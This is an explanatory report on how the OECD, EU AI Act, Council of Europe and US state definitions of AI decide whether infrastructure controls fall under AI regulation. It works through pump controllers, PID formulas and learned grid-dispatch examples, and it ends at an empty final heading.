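# How the legal definition of AI decides which infrastructure automation gets regulated

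## How infrastructure is automated and how laws select what they cover

Power grids, water systems and hospitals depend on automatic control equipment, which measures a physical quantity, such as a water level or the frequency of an electricity supply, and acts on the measurement without waiting for a person. Much of this equipment follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, and some follows patterns that software has extracted from data. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually cover only part of this equipment, and which part depends on how they define AI, what the equipment does and who runs it.

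Whether a legal definition of AI covers a pump can depend on how the pump is controlled. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two stations in a city in eastern China, with seven pumps in total, that empty the tanks where sewage and stormwater collect. At the larger station, the first sewage pump starts when the water in the tank reaches 0.8 metres and stops when it falls to 0.5. The second starts at 1.0 metres, and two stormwater pumps start at 1.2 and 1.4. An engineer could instead have a neural network control all seven pumps, after training it on thousands of simulated storms to switch them on and off in the pattern that kept the simulated streets driest.

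Both the fixed rule and the neural network can fail to prevent street flooding. The fixed rule starts a pump only when the tank has filled to the set level, which may be too late in a sudden storm. When Tian and colleagues simulated the rule in ten recorded storms, flooding and sewer overflow released between 25,000 and 208,000 cubic metres of water per storm. The neural network could fail in a storm unlike any in its training data, or because the simulator misrepresented a pipe. Yet a law on AI may cover the neural network and not the fixed rule.

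Conventional control is automatic control that follows rules, formulas or fixed settings engineers specified in advance. Learned control is automatic control based at least partly on a model fitted to data or trained by trial and error.

### From relays to learned controllers

The simplest automatic devices do one thing at one threshold. An interlock blocks an unsafe action, such as starting a pump while its outlet valve is shut. A protection relay opens a circuit breaker when current, voltage or frequency leaves a set range. Chemical and nuclear plants use safety instrumented systems, which are larger and bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Engineers often keep these systems separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in the controls cannot disable them, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US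 standards institute.

Automation based on fixed thresholds can operate on a very large scale. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost about 2,100 megawatts of generation while holding 1,000 megawatts of fast response, according to the UK government's *GB POWER SYSTEM* (2019), and the grid's frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to below the statutory limit of 49.5. At 48.8 hertz, an automatic scheme cut off more than a million customers. National Grid ESO, which ran the grid, explained that the regional network companies had set the scheme's parameters beforehand and that the scheme turned off 5% of supply to protect the other 95%. About 600 megawatts of small local generation disconnected at the same point, which worked against the purpose of the cut. The UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened on August 9th* lists a few hospitals, a water treatment works and an airport among the services affected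 during the incident. It also reports that power converters on trains tripped at 49.0 hertz and that some trains stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop.

A feedback controller acts continuously. It compares a measurement with a target, the set point, and adjusts a valve or motor to shrink the difference. The commonest form is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) cites a 1989 Japanese study that found PID in over 90% of control loops, and a 2002 US survey that found it in 97% of regulatory loops in the petrochemical, power and manufacturing industries. Those counts are old, but the method is cheap to install and needs little computing power, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives as the reason for its spread. In slightly simpler notation than the textbook's, the controller's output *u*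 at any moment is

$$u = K_P\,e + K_I \int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

where *e* is the error, meaning the set point minus the measurement. The proportional term responds to the error now, the integral term to the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. The three gains, written *K*, fix how strongly each counts.

Suppose a drinking-water tank should stand at 3.0 metres. The controller started five minutes ago, when the level was 2.7, and the level has since risen steadily to 2.8. The error is now 0.2 metres. It has averaged 0.25 metres over five minutes, so the integral is 1.25 metre-minutes, and it is shrinking by 0.02 metres a minute. With gains of 100, 8 and 50, and the output read as a percentage of full valve opening, the sum is

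$$u = 100(0.2) + 8(1.25) + 50(-0.02) = 20 + 10 - 1 = 29$$

and the inlet valve opens to 29%. Had the level stuck at 2.8 metres, the integral would have gone on growing and the valve would have opened further. Badly chosen gains make the level swing above and below its target, so the safety of the tank depends on numbers that an engineer picked.

Supervisory control software, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), supervises many such local controllers. Water companies and grid operators use it. A control centre collects readings from pumping stations or substations at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and sends back new set points. Programmers specify the acceptable ranges and what should happen when a reading falls outside them. A water company might use the software to raise a reservoir's target level before the morning peak, and the controllers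 on site then operate the valves.

With mathematical optimisation, engineers write a model of the system, a goal and a set of limits, rather than a response to each situation. The software then searches for the action that best meets the goal within those limits. Grid operators use it to find the cheapest mix of power stations that will meet demand without overloading a line. For the Chinese drainage network, Tian and colleagues built a version that simulates the next thirty minutes, searches for the pump schedule that spills least, carries out the first ten minutes of it and starts again. Across the ten storms, it cut flooding and overflow by 79% to 95% compared with the fixed rule. The researchers gave it perfect rain forecasts, readings from every point in the network and unlimited computing time, assumptions they call unrealistic. Each search took over 1,000 seconds, longer than the ten-minute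 interval between decisions. The result is therefore an upper limit on what optimisation could do for this network in practice.

Expert systems apply if-then rules that programmers have drawn from specialists' knowledge. The software matches facts against the rules' conditions, and the conclusion of one rule can satisfy the condition of another. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, chained several hundred rules to suggest antibiotics for serious infections. Computer scientists of the time regarded expert systems as AI, although people had written every rule. What people call AI has changed since then. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy as saying, "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

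A learned forecasting model makes predictions but does not control equipment. To forecast electricity demand, analysts fit a model to years of data on consumption, temperature and dates, and the model then estimates the next day's load hour by hour. An operator or an optimisation program uses the estimate to decide which power stations to have ready. If the forecast is far too low, the grid may run short, but only because the operator or program relied on it.

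A learned controller issues the commands itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) describes how one was trained. A neural network receives the state of a simulated water network and changes the pump speeds, and the simulator returns the new state and a numerical reward. Over many rounds, the neural network gets better at estimating which action yields the most reward in each state, and the controller acts on those estimates. Because it needs the simulator only during training, it can then run in real time however large the water network is.

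The evidence that such controllers do better comes mostly from simulations and small rigs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Intelligent Water Level Control* reports that a controller trained in simulation and loaded onto a hobbyist's circuit board tracked the water level 22% better than PID. Safety is less settled, and *Combined Sewer Overflow and flooding Reduction through a Safe Real-Time Control* lists it among the things that still need improvement in learned control of sewers. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) combined learning with formal methods that restrict the controller of a Danish stormwater pond to safe actions, and in simulation the controller was safe and close to optimal. Fixed rules can fail too, because they cover only what their author thought to include. In a test case from *pystorms* (2021), a set of simulated drainage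 networks, a fixed rule kept two basins from flooding but let the outflow exceed its limit of 0.5 cubic metres a second, because the rule did not include that limit.

Real installations mix these techniques, and some are hard to classify. Niculescu-Faida and Popescu (2025), in *Combined Particle Swarm Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Water Level Control*, regulate a Romanian reservoir with an ordinary PID formula whose gains are set partly by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training just described. The basic formula is a century old, but the controller counts as learned control because part of its behaviour is learned. Tian and colleagues also tested a controller built on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. It cut flooding and overflow by 69% to 91%, but under its instructions it could switch pumps on but not off, and the old water-level rule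 takes over whenever its proposals fail a check. The legal answer can depend on whether a lawyer treats the language model, the pump controls or the whole station as "the system".

### Three tests before any duty applies

Schuett separates what a regulation covers (its material scope) from whom it covers (its personal scope), and both from where and when it applies. For infrastructure, the "what" usually splits in two, which leaves three tests. The definition test is whether a system counts as AI under the law in question. The use test is whether the system's purpose or setting brings it under the law's heavier duties. The operator test is whether the law covers the body running the system. They form a path with an exit at each step:

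1. Does the system meet the law's definition of AI? If not, the law places no duties on it.
2. Is it put to a use that the law singles out? If not, the heavier duties fall away, though lighter ones may remain.
3. Does the law cover the body that runs it? If not, that body owes nothing under this law, though the supplier might.
4. If all three answers are yes, the heavier duties apply.

Imagine a law that defines AI as learned systems, singles out the control of drainage and water supply, and binds public bodies only.

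| System | Definition test | Use test | Operator test | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's pump controller with fixed water levels | Fails | Not reached | Not reached | No |
| City's learned forecast of its office electricity bills | Passes | Fails | Not reached | No |
| Private company's learned pump controller | Passes | Passes | Fails | No |
| City's learned pump controller | Passes | Passes | Passes | Yes |

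Three of these systems run pumps and could flood the same street, but the law's duties apply to only one. The city's fixed-level controller falls into a definitional gap, because the law's definition of AI excludes it regardless of its risk. The private company's controller is excluded for a different reason, so a wider definition of AI would not bring it under the law.

### Escaping an AI law and escaping all law

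A system that an AI law doesn't cover may still be subject to many other laws. The city's fixed-level pumps may need a permit that limits how much sewage the network can spill, and they may have to meet electrical safety rules. The gap is AI-specific if rules like these cover the danger, and complete only if no binding rule does.

A law limited to learned systems would not cover the disconnection scheme used in Britain's 2019 power cut, because the scheme ran on preset thresholds. This gap is specific to AI law, since the frequency limit of 49.5 hertz was statutory and official investigations followed the power cut. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, the final report of a government-led committee on energy emergencies, reviewed the reserve policy, the disconnection scheme and the effect on essential services.

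A controller may be subject to many non-AI laws without any of them requiring anyone to examine its logic before it fails. A spill limit, for example, applies to what leaves the pipe, so a city can comply for years without anyone testing how its pump controller behaves in an extreme storm. AI laws tend to require testing, documentation and human supervision before and during use.

### Ways of drawing the line

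Legislators and regulators have set the scope of their rules in three ways. A broad AI definition covers systems that learn, reason from rules or search for the best action, and may include expert systems and optimisation. A narrow AI definition covers only systems that learn, or little more. A technology-neutral rule applies based on what a system does or what its failure causes, whether or not it uses AI, as grid reliability standards do. The breadth of a definition can depend on a single word. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU both base their definitions on whether a system "infers" how to generate its outputs.

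Schuett argues that laws should not use the term AI to define their scope. The definitions available at the time, most of which predate today's statutes, covered harmless game-playing programs, and some missed dangerous machines. Defining AI as a system that achieves its goals, for example, would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Schuett proposes that legislators start from the risk and name the techniques, applications or capabilities that cause it. In the case of the pumps, a rule that named reinforcement learning would still cover the trained controller but not the fixed one, while a rule that named only the ability to act physically on the environment would cover both.

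A technology-neutral regulation that sets the same requirements for every controller may require too little of trained controllers or burden fixed ones with uninformative paperwork. An inspector can read a rule that starts a pump at 0.8 metres and work out what it will do in any storm. The inspector cannot do that with a neural network, and needs to know what data it was trained on and how it behaved in conditions outside that data.

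## The OECD definition of an AI system

Many AI laws start from a definition that the OECD, a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, agreed in 2019 and revised in 2023. Ministers adopted the first version on 22 May 2019 as part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of principles for governments and for the people who build and run AI. An expert group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions and universities did the preparatory work in four meetings. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) links the definition to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Like the textbook, the OECD counts logic, search and planning as AI, as well as learning.

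### From the 2019 text to the 2023 text

Both versions begin with "a machine-based system" but differ after that. The 2019 text appears in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*.

| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | can "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
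| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" |
| Surroundings it can influence | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| How systems vary | in autonomy | in autonomy and in "adaptiveness after deployment" |

The 2019 definition did not specify how a machine had to reach its decisions. Read literally, it covers a float switch, in which a float rises with the water and closes an electrical contact that starts a pump. The switch is a machine, an engineer set its objective, and it arguably makes a decision that influences a real environment.

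The word "infers" could exclude such a device, but the OECD gave a different reason for adding it. In a post on the revision, the OECD said the new phrase stresses the role of input, which may come from people or machines and may include rules as well as data. The Recommendation does not list narrowing the definition among the aims of the 2023 changes.

The OECD changed the wording on objectives partly because of large language models. A system like ChatGPT acquires its objectives by imitating human text and from human feedback, not through explicit programming. The OECD's other example is a self-driving car that follows traffic rules without representing their purpose of protecting lives. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the principles apply to software that produces text, images or video, although it regards content as a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. "Physical"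 replaced "real" because a virtual environment is also real in that it responds to the system's actions.

Adaptiveness means that a system keeps changing after installation, as when speech recognition adjusts to its user's voice. The OECD describes this as a feature of one important group of AI systems, so a controller that never changes after installation can still meet the definition.

### What the explanatory memorandum includes

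The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on the new definition in March 2024. Its companion post, *What is AI?*, summarizes the main points and acknowledges that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software.

The memorandum includes machine learning, in which software derives a model from training data. It also includes symbolic or knowledge-based systems, which reason from explicit descriptions of things and their relations. People may write those descriptions by hand, so an expert system such as MYCIN falls within the OECD's idea of AI. The post's example of a hand-built system is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, and it found good moves largely by searching through possible continuations of the game.

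The memorandum sorts objectives by where they come from. A developer may write an objective directly into the software as a function to maximise or minimise, as in planning algorithms and reinforcement learning. An objective may also be implicit in a rule. The memorandum's example is a driving system with a rule to stop if the traffic light is red. The rule's purpose is to avoid accidents, but that purpose is not written in the code. Other objectives are implicit in training data, or emerge only as a system learns what its users want.

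Engineers usually use "inference" for the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output. The memorandum also applies the term to building the system, when a model "is derived from inputs/data". For the finished system, the OECD's earlier post had described inference as processing input through one or more models and their algorithms. Together the definitions are circular, because the memorandum describes a model as the part of an AI system that makes inferences. Neither document specifies how complex a rule must be to count as a model.

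### Three controllers under the definition

A trained pump scheduler clearly meets the definition. Suppose a water company trains a neural network on simulated days of demand to choose which pumps run each hour. Its objective is the reward that the engineers wrote, its model comes from data, and its output controls the pumps. A much simpler trained system would also qualify. The memorandum mentions decision-tree learning, which extracts a tree of if-then conditions from data. This method could produce the same rule used at the Chinese pumping station, to start a pump when the water reaches 0.8 metres. Because the rule would be derived from data, the system would still meet the memorandum's description of inference.

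If the company retrains the scheduler every season, the system is also adaptive, which the OECD considers highly significant for regulation. The results of a safety test done at installation may no longer hold after the model changes. Assurance would then have to cover every future version under every possible sequence of data, which is much harder than testing a fixed system. The OECD suggests building automated tests into the retraining.

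A hand-built predictive controller for a sewer network has no learned components. In the version that Tian and colleagues tested, engineers wrote the simulation, the goal and the limits. It closely resembles Deep Blue because people supplied the rules of the system and a search found good moves. The memorandum covers hand-built models and lists planning algorithms among systems with explicit objectives. There is therefore a strong case that the controller is an AI system, even though it uses conventional control methods.

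The float switch is the difficult case. It receives an input, and its output changes a physical environment. Its objective, preventing a flood, is implicit in the height of the float, just as avoiding accidents is implicit in the traffic-light rule. The OECD also says its definition covers systems "ranging from simple to complex".

However, the traffic-light rule is part of a driving system that must also recognise the light and steer the car. The example shows where an objective can be found, but not that a device consisting of one such rule is AI. It is also hard to see what a float switch works out, since the engineer decided in advance what it would do at every water level. An expert system also follows rules written in advance, but it chains many of them together to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down individually. The OECD does not specify how much chaining is enough. A lawyer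 could reasonably exclude the float switch, but would be relying on a judgement about what "infers" means.

The PID controller, which adjusts a valve using a formula with three gains, raises the same difficulty more sharply. The OECD's post describes a deep neural network as a "parameterised algebraic expression" made of addition, multiplication and some nonlinear operations. A digital PID controller also computes a parameterised expression from additions and multiplications. A more promising distinction is how the parameters are set, since an engineer usually picks the gains, while training sets a neural network's weights. The definition would then cover the Romanian reservoir controller, whose gains came partly from reinforcement learning. But it would not clearly exclude ordinary PID controllers, because the memorandum also accepts models that people build by hand.

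Autonomy does not determine whether a system counts as AI either. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) applies the definition, without revising it, to AI agents, which are systems that perceive and act somewhat independently in pursuit of goals. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the paper distinguishes autonomy (acting without direct human involvement) from agency, which includes forming goals and reasoning over the long term. Its example of autonomy without agency is a thermostat. The paper also describes four levels of autonomy, from systems that only recommend an action to systems that act entirely alone. A float switch would be at the highest level because nobody approves each pump start, while a neural network that only advises a grid operator would be at the lowest, although it is much more obviously AI.

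### Breadth without binding duties

The uncertainty about whether float switches count as AI has caused few practical problems for the OECD, because its recommendations are not legally binding. They express a political commitment, and the OECD expects the countries that sign up to do their best to implement them, but no regulator could fine an operator for failing to follow them. The principles are also flexible. If a float switch counted as AI, its operator should be able to override or repair it when it went wrong, and should keep records suited to the context. A manual pump control and a maintenance log might be enough.

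The OECD chose a broad definition because its principles would not have applied to any system that a narrow one left out. It left others to narrow the definition, acknowledging that "additional criteria may be needed" to apply it in a specific context and that its text does not pre-empt any country's regulatory choices. The OECD also notes that a simple system can still carry risk, although proving its safety may be easier.

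The OECD revised the Recommendation again in May 2024. It changed the principles, including by adding the point about overriding and repairing systems, but kept the 2023 definition. The next formal report on whether the text remains relevant is due by May 2029.

### The wording in treaties and statutes

The OECD wanted legislators to use its definition. In its post on the 2023 revision, it argued that governments need a definition as a foundation for regulating AI, and that a shared one would help their rules work together. The OECD now says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition. The EU's AI Act uses most of the same words, but its recitals and official guidance narrow their meaning. In the United States, Congress adopted wording close to the 2019 text in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Aspen Digital's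 *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) traces that wording to the OECD's definition.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, copied the 2023 definition almost word for word into its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms the source and contrasts AI with simpler traditional software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons". That contrast would exclude the float switch, and perhaps also the hand-written expert systems that the OECD includes. The predictive sewer controller could be included or excluded, because people wrote its model and its goal but not its response to each storm. The same definition can therefore cover different systems depending on which commentary a lawyer reads. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, and countries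 may specify the definition further in their own law as long as they do not limit its scope.

The treaty is not yet in force. Wahl writes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026, 21 parties had signed and only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

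American states have put the wording into statutes. MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* finds the 2019 phrasing nearly verbatim in most state bills. Utah's version, enacted in 2024, covers any machine-based system that "makes predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It doesn't mention objectives or use the word "infers", so a float switch fits it at least as easily as it fits the OECD's 2019 text. *The Patchwork Problem* (2026), by the law firm Much Shelist, argues that most legislatures define AI too broadly and uses Utah as an example.

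When a statute uses the definition to decide which systems it covers, a company whose software meets the definition may owe duties that a court can enforce, and it may need lawyers to work out whether the software "infers". A legislature that keeps the broad wording has to narrow the law somewhere else. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined AI in nearly the OECD's 2023 words but concentrated on "consequential decisions", meaning those that significantly affect a consumer's access to, or the cost of, things like housing, employment, health care or an essential government service. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the AI's contribution also had to be capable of altering the outcome. A trained sewer controller would have met Colorado's definition of AI, but it would not have been making consequential decisions because it makes no decision about a particular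 consumer. Software that chose which households to disconnect for unpaid water bills might have met both requirements, if water supply counted as an essential government service.

Colorado replaced the act in 2026, before it took effect. The WBK Firm's *State Regulatory Developments* attributes the change to the US Justice Department's intervention in a lawsuit over the old act, so the repeal is not good evidence that the OECD's wording had failed. According to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*, the new law covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce output that helps make a decision about an individual, whether or not the technology relies on inference. Routine tools such as calculators and firewalls are exempt. A neural network that runs a city's storm pumps on water levels and rainfall falls outside the law because it doesn't process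 personal data, though a hand-written formula that scores applicants for housing can fall under it. Violations carry penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

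## The EU definition and learned shortcuts in grid dispatch

The EU's AI Act defines AI in nearly the same words as the OECD, but its first draft defined it by listing techniques. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, adopted that draft on 21 April 2021. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a working paper with comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, reproduces the definition. AI meant software built with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people had set.

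Annex I of the proposed AI Act listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. Grid operators' optimisation software would therefore have counted as AI, even if engineers had written all of it by hand.

Critics objected mainly that the annex would have covered many conventional programs, according to Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* Others feared that a list would miss future techniques, or that the EU could not update it fast enough. The Council of the European Union, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, set out its position in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). It deleted the annex and limited AI to systems developed through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based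 approaches. It also added a sentence stating that a system using "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" should not count as AI. That sentence was in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles, which help courts interpret unclear articles but are not themselves binding.

The same text described AI systems as able to "infer" how to achieve their objectives, a year before the OECD adopted the word. The governments wanted to separate AI from simpler software, but the OECD did not give that reason for its own change.

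After the annex was deleted, the Council's recitals still listed "search and optimisation methods" under both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. They also listed logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, as machine learning. The final law, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), omits these lists, so a lawyer can argue either that the legislators always regarded optimisation as AI or that they dropped it on purpose.

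The final law defines an AI system in Article 3(1) and explains the definition in recital 12. The recital still excludes systems based on rules written solely by people, but includes approaches that "infer from encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task". The law-firm blog Data Protection Report describes this as a contradiction, because people also write the rules of an expert system.

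The two statements are compatible if an AI system may use rules as premises for reasoning but may not consist only of rules. Rossi, Gennari and colleagues, who are lawyers and bioengineers, take this view in *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*, which applies the definition to robotic legs. One algorithm they discuss detects when an artificial leg has touched the ground by checking whether a signal exceeds a threshold that the user has set. They consider this rule-based and outside the Act. The program that starts a sewage pump at 0.8 metres works in the same way, so it should be outside the Act too.

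### The seven elements of the definition

The Commission released the guidelines on the definition that the Act requires in February 2025. In April, the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) that the Commission had approved them but not yet formally adopted them. The adopted version, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is numbered C(2025) 5053 and dated 29 July 2025. It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines divide Article 3(1) into seven elements.

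| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on machines and is "computationally driven" | Arguably a mechanical float switch |
| Autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Fully manual systems |
| Adaptiveness | May keep learning after installation | Nothing, because it is optional |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit goals | Very little |
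| Inference | Uses AI techniques to work out how to generate outputs | Most conventional software |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Very little |
| Influence | Affects physical or virtual surroundings | Very little |

In most cases, whether a system counts as AI under the definition depends on whether it infers. The fixed-level pump program meets every required element except inference. It runs on a computer, starts the pumps without a person, has the implicit objective of preventing a flood, and moves water.

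Recital 12 defines autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention. Ordinary automation also has this ability, so the definition does not separate learned control from conventional control. Poretschkin points out that autonomy can also mean relying on what a system has learned rather than on what its designer knew, which would separate them. The guidelines make the recital's definition slightly less clear by describing an autonomous output as one that a human has not "explicitly and exactly specified".

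The European Commission applies the test of inference mainly to the period when engineers build the system. A neural network trained once and then frozen therefore still counts as AI, although it learns nothing in use. Under the Commission's guidelines, an element of the definition may also be present only while engineers build a system or only while it runs.

### What the guidelines include and exclude

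Paragraph 39 of the guidelines explains the logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It closely follows the Council's 2022 recital and lists expert systems and "search and optimisation methods" among them. One example is early medical software similar to MYCIN.

Paragraphs 40 to 51 describe systems outside the definition. According to paragraph 41, some of these can infer "in a narrow manner" but have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. The exclusions fall into four groups. The middle column gives the Commission's examples, and the last column gives comparable infrastructure software.

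| Excluded group | The Commission's example | Infrastructure counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Improving mathematical optimisation | A learned model that helps allocate a satellite's power and bandwidth | A neural network that approximates grid dispatch |
| Basic data processing | A database search for last month's buyers of a product | A program that starts a pump at 0.8 metres |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead using a hand-written scoring formula | A hand-written search for a good pump schedule |
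| Simple prediction | Last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast | Last week's average demand as tomorrow's forecast |

Under paragraph 55 of the guidelines, a system that learns to estimate energy consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and consumers' behaviour is AI. The guidelines exclude a system that predicts the average, even if it technically uses machine learning. Many ordinary statistical forecasts fall between these examples, and the guidelines give no rule for classifying them.

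The OECD gave the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of hand-built AI, but the European Commission excludes a chess program of much the same design from the EU definition because it doesn't need to learn from data. The hand-built predictive sewer controller could therefore count as AI under paragraph 39 and as an excluded heuristic under paragraph 48.

The treatment of optimisation is harder to explain. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that "accelerate and approximate" well-established optimisation methods, even when they use machine learning to do so. Read literally alongside paragraph 39, this means that a hand-written optimiser counts as AI but a neural network that imitates it does not.

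Rossi and colleagues see no difficulty, because they take paragraph 42 to mean that any system that only optimises is outside the Act. Their reading treats the optimiser and its imitator the same way, but it leaves little for the words "search and optimisation methods" in paragraph 39 to cover.

A later law also counts against their reading. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added a list of codes showing which kinds of high-risk AI systems each assessment body is competent to assess. One code covers "AI systems based on search and optimisation". The list does not define AI or make every optimiser an AI system, but the legislators would hardly have created this code if they thought that no optimiser could be one.

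### A dispatch problem with two power plants

Dispatch is the decision about how much each power plant should generate. Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts (MW). Plant A generates electricity for €20 per megawatt-hour, but the line that connects it to the city can carry only 80 MW. Plant B is inside the city and costs €50 per megawatt-hour. If *a* and *b* are the two plants' outputs in megawatts, the problem is

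$$\min_{a,b}\; 20a + 50b \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + b = 150,\quad a \le 80,\quad a, b \ge 0$$

Each megawatt moved from plant B to plant A saves €30 an hour, so a solver raises plant A's output until the line reaches capacity. Plant A then generates 80 MW and plant B the remaining 70 MW. The cost is 80 × €20 + 70 × €50, or €5,100 an hour.

Real grids have many more plants and lines, and the full calculation, called AC optimal power flow, includes voltages and the physics of alternating current. These additions make the equations nonlinear and slow to solve. An engineer can train a neural network on thousands of solved cases to compute a proposed dispatch directly from the demand.

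Suppose such a network outputs a dispatch of 84 MW from plant A and 66 MW from plant B. Supply still equals demand, and the cost falls to 84 × 20 + 66 × 50, or €4,980 an hour, but the line carries 4 MW (5%) more than its limit. The €120 saving comes entirely from exceeding that limit. If the overload lasts, the line heats up, and a protection relay may disconnect it and cut off more than half of the city's supply.

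### Whether paragraph 42 excludes the network

The operator can reasonably argue that the network is not AI. The network approximates a well-established optimisation method to save time, and the European Commission expressly excludes learned models that stand in for part of an optimisation problem "while maintaining performance". The satellite example is also close, since machine learning there predicts network traffic and helps divide limited power and bandwidth among transponders, much as dispatch divides demand among plants.

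The arguments against excluding the network are stronger. Paragraph 45 limits the exclusion to adjustments that improve a system's computational performance, as opposed to adjustments of its "decision making models". If the network's output goes straight to the plants, the network is the decision-making model. Paragraph 42 also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. A newly trained network has no such history, even if it imitates a long-established method like optimal power flow.

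The network is also a strong case of inference in technical terms. Poretschkin ranks systems by how far data determine the way they turn inputs into outputs:

- Level 0: people fix the whole calculation in advance.
- Level 1: people fix the formula and data set its numbers, as in ordinary regression.
- Level 2: data choose among options that people have listed.
- Level 3: data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
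- Level 4: data also determine how the system represents its inputs, as in a deep neural network.

Of the readings of the guidelines that Poretschkin considers, the narrowest puts Level 1 outside the definition and Levels 3 and 4 inside it, with Level 2 uncertain. If the dispatch system is a deep neural network, it is at the top of the scale. Paragraph 42 could exclude it only because of what it does, since its technique is plainly machine learning.

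A court would start from Article 3(1) and recital 12, which treat deriving a model from data as a sign of inference and make no exception for models that imitate optimisation. A network that sends its own dispatch to the plants is therefore probably an AI system, despite paragraph 42 of the guidelines, and an operator who relied on the guidelines alone would be taking a risk.

### Speed, cost and broken limits

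The exclusion requires the learned model to maintain "performance", which the guidelines do not define. If performance means cost, the network in the example does better than the solver because its dispatch is 2.4% cheaper, but the grid cannot safely carry that dispatch. Performance in dispatch has to include staying within the grid's physical limits, which the network fails to do in this hour.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tested two designs on 5,000 cases outside their training data. One design predicted voltages and ran 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver. The other predicted the plants' power output and passed it to a power-flow solver, which calculates the voltages and line flows for a given dispatch but doesn't search for a cheaper one. This design was 40 to 140 times faster than the conventional solver. Both reached at least 95.8% cost optimality.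 A 4.2% shortfall on the example's €5,100 would be about €214 an hour.

The faster design produced small mismatches between supply and demand, while the slower one always met demand because the power-flow solver guaranteed it. On average, both had only minor violations of operating limits. But meeting demand is not enough for safety. In the example, the 84 and 66 MW add up to 150, so a power-flow solver would accept them and report the overload without removing it.

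Averages can hide such an overload. *LUMINA* (2026), a benchmark for learned solvers, uses a violation score as its main measure of whether a proposed dispatch is physically feasible:

$$\text{Viol} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{c} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \lVert v_c^{(s)} \rVert_2$$

Here *N* is the number of connection points in the grid, *S* is the set of test cases, and *c* is the type of limit, either the balance of power or the capacity of the lines. The vector *v* lists how far each limit of that type is broken in a test case. Suppose the example's grid has two connection points, and the network is right in 99 of 100 cases but overloads the line by 4 MW in the other. The average overload is 0.04 MW, and dividing by the square root of 2 gives a score of about 0.03. A regulator who saw only the score would not know that the line was overloaded by 5% in one case.

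The operator would have to decide which cases to test, how large a violation to accept, and whether the worst case or the average matters. The guidelines don't specify any of these. If performance decides whether the exclusion applies, the provider must also test the network thoroughly before knowing whether the AI Act requires it to test the network at all. The Act would cover the network only if it failed, so retraining might change whether the same product is covered.

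### Adding a feasibility check

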